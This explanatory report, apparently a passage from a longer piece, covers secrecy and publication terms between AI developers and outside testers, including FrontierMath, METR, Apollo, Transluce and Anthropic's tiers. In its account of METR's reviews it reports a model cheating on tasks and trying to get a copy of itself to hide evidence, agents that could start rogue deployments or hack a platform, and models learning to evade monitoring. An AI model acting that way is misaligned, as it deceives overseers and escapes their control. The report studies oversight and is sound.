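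METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under such terms, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

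Google DeepMind has published less about what its testers may disclose. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers chose their own methods and gave their analyses and raw data to Google, whose experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The institute's comparison gives no terms under which the testers could publish anything themselves. Expert reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still complained that companies disclosed too little about testers' independence and freedom to publish.

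Government agreements add few secrecy rules for testers. Britain's science department, DSIT, signed an agreement with Google in December 2025 that promises the UK AI Security Institute priority access to Google DeepMind's most advanced models. The agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), contains no rules on what the institute's testers must keep secret or may publish. It is voluntary and has no legal force, but it allows for separate binding contracts, which could contain such rules.

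A related research agreement is more open. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI and to publish joint reports. The institute listed monitoring models' written reasoning among the first topics. Joint publication suits shared research, but both sides presumably have to agree on the text, which would make it a poor way for the institute to publish a finding that Google disputed. The agreements that CAISI, the American institute, has with the developers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't compare their confidentiality terms.

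Testers also have reason to keep their prompts secret from developers, because a developer that reads them could train its model to pass that particular test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluators to follow strict confidentiality rules, but it also commits developers not to undermine a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they kept no record of testers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible.

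### FrontierMath and the secret sponsor

Sometimes the arrangement itself is secret. In 2025 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it preferred not to name the organisations it planned to share its model with for testing. A more damaging case involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. Epoch was building a test rather than examining an unreleased model, but it had also agreed to keep its relationship with a developer secret.

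Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), its problems were new and unpublished so that models would not have seen them in training, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

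OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. A contractor for Epoch drew attention to the funding in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed NDAs, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into shared online editors. But according to the post, Epoch had not actively told them that OpenAI was funding the benchmark, and the contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors did not know.

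More than 60 mathematicians contributed to a math benchmark funded by OpenAI. Their NDAs covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Several online commenters worried that OpenAI could use the problems to speed up the development of more powerful models, which some contributors may have wanted to avoid.

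Epoch has given two explanations that are hard to reconcile. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised in a reply to the post, writing that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described a narrower restriction, under which Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that *an AI company* was sponsoring the work.

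Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and its access to the problems. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming it. Such a contract would explain why the public did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many contributors never heard that any AI company was involved. That omission seems to have been Epoch's own failure. Epoch's later account is probably more reliable on this point because it is less flattering to Epoch, but the contract is not public.

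Epoch says it asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. For several weeks, people discussed FrontierMath without knowing who had paid for it. Even in December, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

This mattered for o3's score because OpenAI had tested its own model on problems it already held. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and commenters asked why the promise was not in writing. Some also pointed out that a developer can gain from a test without training on it, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's result was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

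For that purpose, Epoch planned a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too, but would see only the questions, not the solutions. Besiroglu's reply suggested that the set already existed, but the lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and the later clarification described Epoch as "finalizing" it.

Epoch also changed its disclosure policy, promising to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to tell the public about sponsors and their access to the data. It began contacting existing contributors individually. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

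Besiroglu wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch's new policy depends on treating it that way, so if another sponsor insists on staying anonymous, Epoch will have to change the contract or turn down the money.

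## Asking an outsider for advice

Nathan Labenz lost his place on the GPT-4 red team after asking friends what to do about the model. The case for allowing such conversations is that a tester may lack the expertise to judge a finding, the company may refuse to answer the tester's questions, a few discreet advisers add little risk, and a tester who understands a finding will act more wisely than one who doesn't. Developers can answer each point, and they have most reason to dispute the claim about risk.

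### Why a tester might need advice

Dangerous abilities span more subjects than one person can know. An engineer testing a model's hacking skills may come across an answer about toxins and not know whether it would work. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up, recommends in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that evaluators consult subject experts on risks outside their own field at every stage of the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, decides what is too hazardous to publish partly by consulting people in universities, civil society and governments.

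A developer could supply the experts itself. OpenAI recruits biologists to probe its models, so an engineer puzzled by a model's answer could ask the staff to show it to one of them. That works well if the staff agree that the finding deserves attention. If they dismiss it, the engineer needs an independent opinion to tell whether they are right.

Companies also limit which of their own employees testers can ask. In many cases, OpenAI chooses whom its embedded assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's report on the programme that talking to employees helps outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

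An outsider often can't supply the information a tester is missing. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions would work, but doesn't know whether the company plans to fix the problem before release. Labenz mainly wanted to know OpenAI's plans, and his friends knew less about GPT-4 than he did. They were more useful in advising him whom to approach next.

Whether advice makes testers wiser is less certain. The Cognitive Revolution introduced its interview with Karl Koch by describing insiders who must decide, almost entirely alone and under great stress, whether to go to their managers, a regulator or the press. Talking to someone would probably help most people in that position. But the adviser hears only one side, and worried people tend to turn to friends who share their worries. Labenz's friends shared his, and a year later he had a higher opinion of OpenAI's safety work than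 when he consulted them. Even so, they steered him towards the board and away from the press. A tester would do well to consult at least one person who is likely to disagree.

### How much risk do advisers add?

Each additional adviser makes a leak more likely. Labenz consulted several, and one of them told OpenAI. If each adviser independently had a 5% chance of passing on what they heard, the chance of a leak would be 5% with one adviser and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five. The 5% is invented, but the increase in risk is a good reason to ask one or two well-chosen people instead of a whole circle of friends.

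The company also can't check how discreet a tester was, because it can't hear the conversation and the tester has a reason to understate what they revealed. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers in 2026 after accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and gave broken trust as one of its reasons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissals could discourage others from sharing information with outside safety groups.

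A tester can partly meet the objection by asking for advice in writing and keeping a copy. If a dispute follows, the company can read exactly what the adviser learned. This would protect an honest tester, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest one from also having an unrecorded conversation.

Some people also fear that word of a new ability will spur rivals to match it. A developer that hears of a competitor's success learns that the goal is reachable and may spend more to reach it. Labenz believes this fear motivated the person who reported him. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses a related danger. It describes the findings suitable for publication as those that pose minimal "attention hazards", the harm from drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility.

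The risk that an adviser will pass something useful to a rival developer depends on what the adviser hears. Developers already expect each other's next models to be stronger, so they would learn little from hearing that a new model is better at biology. A description of how the company achieved it could help them much more. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A leaked training method could therefore save a rival months of work. A virologist judging a model's answer doesn't need to know how the model was trained. The risk is much greater if the adviser works for another developer or invests in one, so a tester should rule those people out first.

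### How METR limits talk among its own staff

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. A tester might tell one friend that they are busy until March, another that the work involves chemistry, and a third that no model has ever impressed them so much. If the three friends share what they heard, they can work out that a strong unreleased model exists, what it is good at and roughly when its tests will end.

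METR restricts confidential information even among its own employees. Its February 2026 confidentiality policy has six levels, ranging from public information to information that only one project team may see. Staff put the level at the start of the names of documents and Slack channels, so nobody has to remember what is secret. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can generate or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's software. Staff give the model an animal codename and use it for the developer too, as in the "playful-panda lab". More of the staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks, so a researcher can get help with a technique without saying which model it is for.

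The policy also supplies standard replies to the awkward questions that new employees practise answering, because even a truthful denial can reveal something. Suppose a friend knows that METR works with four developers and asks an employee whether the model now being tested comes from the first. The employee says no, then says no again for the second and third. If the employee declines to comment on the fourth, the friend knows which company it is. The only safe approach is to give the same non-answer every time, even when the truthful answer is no and seems harmless.

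A friend who keeps a tester's messages on a personal phone probably has weaker defences than METR, and some of METR's own slips and near-misses have been serious. METR staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR logs and reviews each one to learn from it. METR (2026) disclosed that a database meant to hold only results from public models had accidentally included some output from sensitive ones, and that a bug could have let outsiders read it. METR took the service down when it learned that hackers were targeting it, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes the attackers did not get any of the data.

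These rules suit an organisation that can put several kinds of expert on one project, but a lone tester who followed them would have nobody to ask for advice.

### Hard cases

The information shared with an adviser matters at least as much as the choice of adviser. Suppose an engineer testing an unreleased model receives what look like working instructions for altering a virus, and has a friend who is a virologist.

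If the engineer shows the friend the exact output, the friend can check every step, which is valuable because one wrong step could make the whole procedure fail. But the friend then has the instructions too, and may be able to guess which company's model wrote them. The Frontier Model Forum puts specific model vulnerabilities in its most restricted category, for private disclosure only. The engineer should get permission first, or press the company to have a virologist read the text. If the staff refuse, taking the matter to someone senior in the company would be safer than sending the output to a friend.

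The engineer could instead ask whether a novice could carry out that kind of procedure from written instructions alone. A student might ask the same question, and the answer could be enough to show whether the finding is trivial or alarming. The friend can still guess the reason for the question if they know what the engineer does. The answer will also be general, so the engineer won't find out that the model left out a vital step. Asking the general question is still much better for a first opinion, because the conversation can do little harm.

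Testers may need a lawyer to tell them what their contract forbids, but OpenAI's supplier terms make the contract itself confidential. A company would struggle to justify stopping testers from showing the contract to a lawyer, because lawyers have a professional duty to keep clients' secrets and rarely need to see the dangerous text involved in the testing.

Fellow testers in the same programme already know about the model. OpenAI put the GPT-4 red-teamers in one Slack channel, where they could read each other's findings. Two testers who get the same answer separately can be more confident that it was not a fluke. But a company may have good reasons to keep testers apart. Some may have seen a more sensitive version than others, and agreement between two testers is weaker evidence once they have compared notes. A tester also can't assume that a fellow tester is on their side, since it was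 a fellow tester who reported Labenz.

Asking a colleague at the tester's own organisation can be risky, even though the same employer is responsible for both, because the colleague may be testing a rival's model the same week. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Apollo Research's policy for its own projects is more flexible and lets it share even "secret" ones with selected people inside or outside the organisation, but a developer's secrets would presumably still fall under the developer's contract. The colleague should therefore formally join the project before the two discuss the model.

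### Getting advice while revealing less

A tester who wants an outsider's advice can ask the company for permission. OpenAI's published terms allow a tester to disclose confidential information in a publication if the company agrees in writing beforehand, and the company could also give similar permission for a private conversation. Companies sometimes grant such permission to a whole group. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed its NDAs to let partners share security flaws found with its Mythos model. But asking is awkward when the tester's question is whether the company is behaving responsibly. The company learns of the tester's doubt before the tester knows whether it is justified, and may refuse permission.

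Testers could avoid this by naming a few advisers in the contract. Neither side knows yet what the tests will find, so the company can't refuse because a result is embarrassing. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI already approves each member of an assessor's team in many cases, so approving advisers would add little work, at least there. A company that chose the advisers alone might pick friendly ones, so it would be fairer for the tester to propose the names and the company to object only to people with ties to a competitor or a poor record of keeping secrets.

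An adviser can also sign the same NDA and join the work. METR brought in an adviser this way in 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to beSpacific (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises as a METR contractor alongside two METR employees. An adviser who joins the work can examine the evidence directly instead of relying on a description, but gives up some freedom to speak about it. Recruiting an adviser also takes time, which testers with only a few days of access may not have.

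If none of this is possible, a tester can ask an expert an abstract question, such as what kind of help with laboratory work should delay a release, without describing what the model did. The tester then privately compares the answer with the finding. The expert never learns whether the model gave that kind of help, but also may not hear a detail that would have changed the answer.

### Third Opinion

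Third Opinion is a free service that puts abstract questions to experts on behalf of people who work on advanced AI. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl's organisation OAISIS, now called AIWI, launched it in December 2024. In the launch press release, OAISIS (2024) warned that asking friends or experts directly can be unsafe and may not settle the concern. OAISIS was promoting its own service as an alternative, but Labenz's experience supports the warning about safety.

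AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains how to put a question to independent experts. The user opens a form through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from, and submits a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the user or the company. The service does not store email addresses, so the user must log in again to look for replies. Staff help to reword the question and agree with the user on which experts to approach. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question, and the staff relay answers and follow-up questions. The staff delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

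AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at a fictional company that doesn't publish its safety tests. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. The staff help him ask more generally what should decide whether any lab publishes its tests, and what other leading labs have done. Tom receives answers over three weeks and uses them to argue for a policy change inside the company.

Three weeks is a long time for an outside tester. Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its access would have ended before the experts replied. The experts also can't say whether a particular set of instructions would work, because they don't see them. The service is better suited to questions like Labenz's, about what a responsible company should do before it releases a powerful model.

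A hint about a new ability could still spread, because experts may let a question inform their own research as long as they don't reveal where the idea came from. *Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court might force the founders to hand over conversations they have not yet deleted. Deleting conversations quickly reduces that risk, but it also destroys a record that a tester might later need to prove how little they revealed. Experts must not advise anyone to break a contract.

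AIWI was still offering the service in July 2026. Outside testers can probably use it, although AIWI doesn't mention them specifically. The service is for people who work at the frontier of AI "in some way, shape, or form", and one sample concern is that a company is not following up on problems found in red-teaming. But AIWI now describes its mission as supporting employees, and its checklist covers the conduct of "your organization", which an outside tester could take to mean their own employer rather than the AI company. AIWI encourages people who are unsure whether their question fits to submit it anyway. Labenz has praised the service, but he isn't a neutral reviewer, since AIWI thanks him as one of its supporters.

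### Mutual privacy between developer and tester

All these methods rely on people keeping their promises. Bucknall and colleagues look for arrangements that would need less trust, and point out that testers have secrets too, such as the questions in their tests.

They describe the conflict with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M, so that each side needs something the other wants to withhold.

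| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), architecture, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps information secure |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods, scoring | The exact version of the model, a version without safeguards, training data, sometimes access to the model's inner workings |

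If the model's owner monitors the evaluator's activity for misuse, it will see the test questions even if it doesn't need to read them.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger that a developer will prepare its model for a known test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when its model is being tested and runs the model on its own servers. Testers also can't easily verify a developer's promise not to record what they type.

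Evaluators can partly protect themselves. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and checks whether models score suspiciously better on the others. It gives developers only summary results, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

An easy improvement would be to give each model version an arbitrary identification number. Evaluators could then check that the public received the version they had tested, without learning how the company built it. More ambitious proposals are further off. Developers might one day use cryptography to prove that they had not recorded a tester's questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work that does this. Secure areas on computer chips can run a test while hiding information from both sides, but an early demonstration could handle only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

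Greater privacy for testers also has drawbacks. Anthropic once wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour in one of its models if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can give the tester more information instead, and that the extra independence may be worth some duplicated work. They also recognise that most testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a tester's privacy terms can refuse the testing.

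Better technology wouldn't help the engineer with the virus instructions much. A secure chip can hide a model's weights, but it can't stop someone who has read a dangerous answer from describing it to a friend, or help them find out whether the answer would work. Bucknall and colleagues' other proposal, a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and confirms facts to each side, would help more. If the intermediary also had a virologist on staff, the engineer could get an expert opinion without the secret spreading further. Developers would have to give up some control over testing, and both sides would have to agree on an intermediary they trusted.

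## Who decides what a tester may publish

Most agreements give the developer publication review, the right to read a tester's report before it appears and sometimes to block it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing. By the end of 2026, several testing organisations had negotiated more freedom to publish. How much a reader can learn from a report depends on which terms the testers accepted.

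### Four ways to divide control

Suppose a tester stages 100 attempts by an AI agent to hide its actions from a company's monitoring, and the monitoring misses 30. The tester concludes that the monitoring is weak, but the company would rather nobody knew. The agreement between them determines what the tester may publish.

| Arrangement | What might appear | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
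| Whole-report approval: the developer must approve everything | Possibly nothing | Criticism that appears is credible, because the developer could have stopped it. Silence means little |
| Evidence approval: the developer decides only which non-public facts the tester may use | "The monitoring is weak", perhaps without the figure of 30 | The conclusion is the tester's own, but the proof may be missing |
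| Listed redactions: the developer may cut only agreed kinds of information | The conclusion and probably the figure, without details of how the monitoring works | The conclusion is the tester's own, but there may be cuts that nobody has pointed out |
| Disputable redactions: the developer may cut, and the tester may publicly object | The same, plus a note that the company cut important evidence and the tester disagrees | Roughly how much to take on trust |

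Requiring a developer's approval for whole reports distorts the public's overall view of test results the most, even if every published report is accurate. If four of ten reports find a serious problem and developers block two of those four, the public sees eight reports. Serious problems then seem to turn up in 25% of tests instead of 40%.

Real agreements mix these types. How much a company may redact also matters, because one that is allowed to cut any non-public fact can remove nearly all the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion.

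### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could legally have blocked only the parts that depended on non-public information.

In the published report, METR said it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI could have kept those incidents out of the report. Its decision to include them makes them easy to believe, and supports METR's statement that the review did not change its conclusions.

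METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. This is limited reassurance, since METR knew only about the incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR also warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might simply have learned to avoid detection. Testing a model before release could not rule this out, and doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

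METR did not object to the review. It thought developers were right to check for accidental leaks, and it was glad to try new kinds of testing without the "additional friction" of formal oversight.

### One report on four companies

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under a form of evidence approval. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small ones, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

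METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It made minor corrections in response and added some information.

None of the companies could veto the report, but until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without a public announcement. A company could therefore read its private report before deciding whether to stay. Readers know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

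The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR assured readers that it had flagged every important redaction, but this relied on its own judgement of what was important.

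METR also chose to leave some things out. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors drop weak claims anyway, but METR listed this among the ways the relationships had influenced its work, so the report probably errs slightly in the companies' favour.

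### A long private report and a short public one

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. This arrangement is closest to one where the developer may redact only listed kinds of information, although "sensitive information" is a very broad category.

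The researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, although METR had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. Readers who notice a detail missing from the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed it or the researchers left it out for brevity. METR had seen more of OpenAI's systems than a tester normally does, but could tell the public less about what was missing. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

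### Trade secrets and METR's October proposals

In the second week of October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried the findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators said the companies and evaluators argue over redactions when a trade secret is also evidence of risk.

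The attacks that METR (2026) disclosed in August show that testers do have security problems. Control over publication would not have helped, because attackers can steal information before a report is published. Such control also does little to stop an assessor from taking what they learned to a rival, which is the companies' other fear. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors address that risk separately, through conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict how soon an assessor can work for a competitor.

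On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on assessors' access. Employees are more likely to admit a problem when no manager is listening. Timely publication matters because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people are using it. Readers can decide how far to trust the conclusions if they know what the assessor couldn't see.

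None of this would require METR to publish a trade secret. An assessor who interviews an employee in private is still bound by an NDA, a report can come out on time with some lines removed, and the assessor can disclose that something was cut without revealing what it was. METR's proposals and the companies' fears are therefore easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, and they conflict mainly when the secret is the best evidence of risk.

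### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new arrangements the day after METR made its proposals. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
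| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge the cuts | Reuters names none |
| Top | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early ones with more limited rights, and it was still in talks with Hugging Face.

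SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The case for requiring approval before publication is probably strongest in biology, because a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic has said that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while judging its work. Anthropic may only want to see that SecureBio handles secrets well, but it would be better if the company set out in advance what SecureBio must do to gain that access and freedom.

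METR's six embedded staff have much more freedom. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic normally withholds details of model architecture, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when they matter enough. Keeping the team's work from METR's other researchers makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents some of the people best able to spot a mistake from checking the team's reasoning.

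Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope and limits of the work.

The categories are less clear. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but Reuters lists the same three as things METR can't see. If both are right and the list is complete, most of what Anthropic could cut would be information METR never had. Anthropic probably reserves the right to cut other information too, since its own examples of commercially sensitive material are computing power and details of training.

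### When a company cuts most of the evidence

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed what disputable redactions look like in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic says this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The terms also differed, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just narrow categories. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

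METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Readers can't judge between those interpretations because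 they can't see the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

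That is a good argument for hiding techniques but a weaker one for hiding totals, because a competitor who learns how much Anthropic's research has sped up doesn't learn how to copy the speedup. METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates may have exposed the methods behind them, but only METR and Anthropic can know.

METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic must have disliked. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".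 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it would have had a strong motive to remove that sentence if it had had the right to approve METR's whole report.

When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both the original and the updated version, each with an appendix on how the two differed. Readers can therefore see which criticisms METR softened or dropped after hearing more from the company, without Anthropic having to reveal any secrets. METR also promised another update if Anthropic's changes to the public report affected METR's opinions.

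### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. A delay could also push an awkward finding past a product launch, so a good agreement would limit the reasons for a delay and its length.

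Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and will publish two reports. Under the main terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal.

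Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over information that nobody wrote down, which is the most useful evidence from interviews.

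Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception in its models. It can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

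Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an internal one, the public would read only about the deception that was caught. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. Its agreement therefore gives it a route to the board, whereas Labenz needed friends to find him a director. The committee can question OpenAI's managers about the internal model, but the public has to trust the committee to do so.

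METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its researchers will study the inner workings of models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

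OpenAI came closest to METR's October proposals on openness about limits. It was furthest from them on private interviews, because it controls many of the assessors' contacts with staff and requires confirmation of what employees tell Apollo. Whether publication is prompt will depend on how often OpenAI asks for delays. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

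### The White House accord and AEF-1

Anthropic and OpenAI both connected their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News reports that they signed it along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

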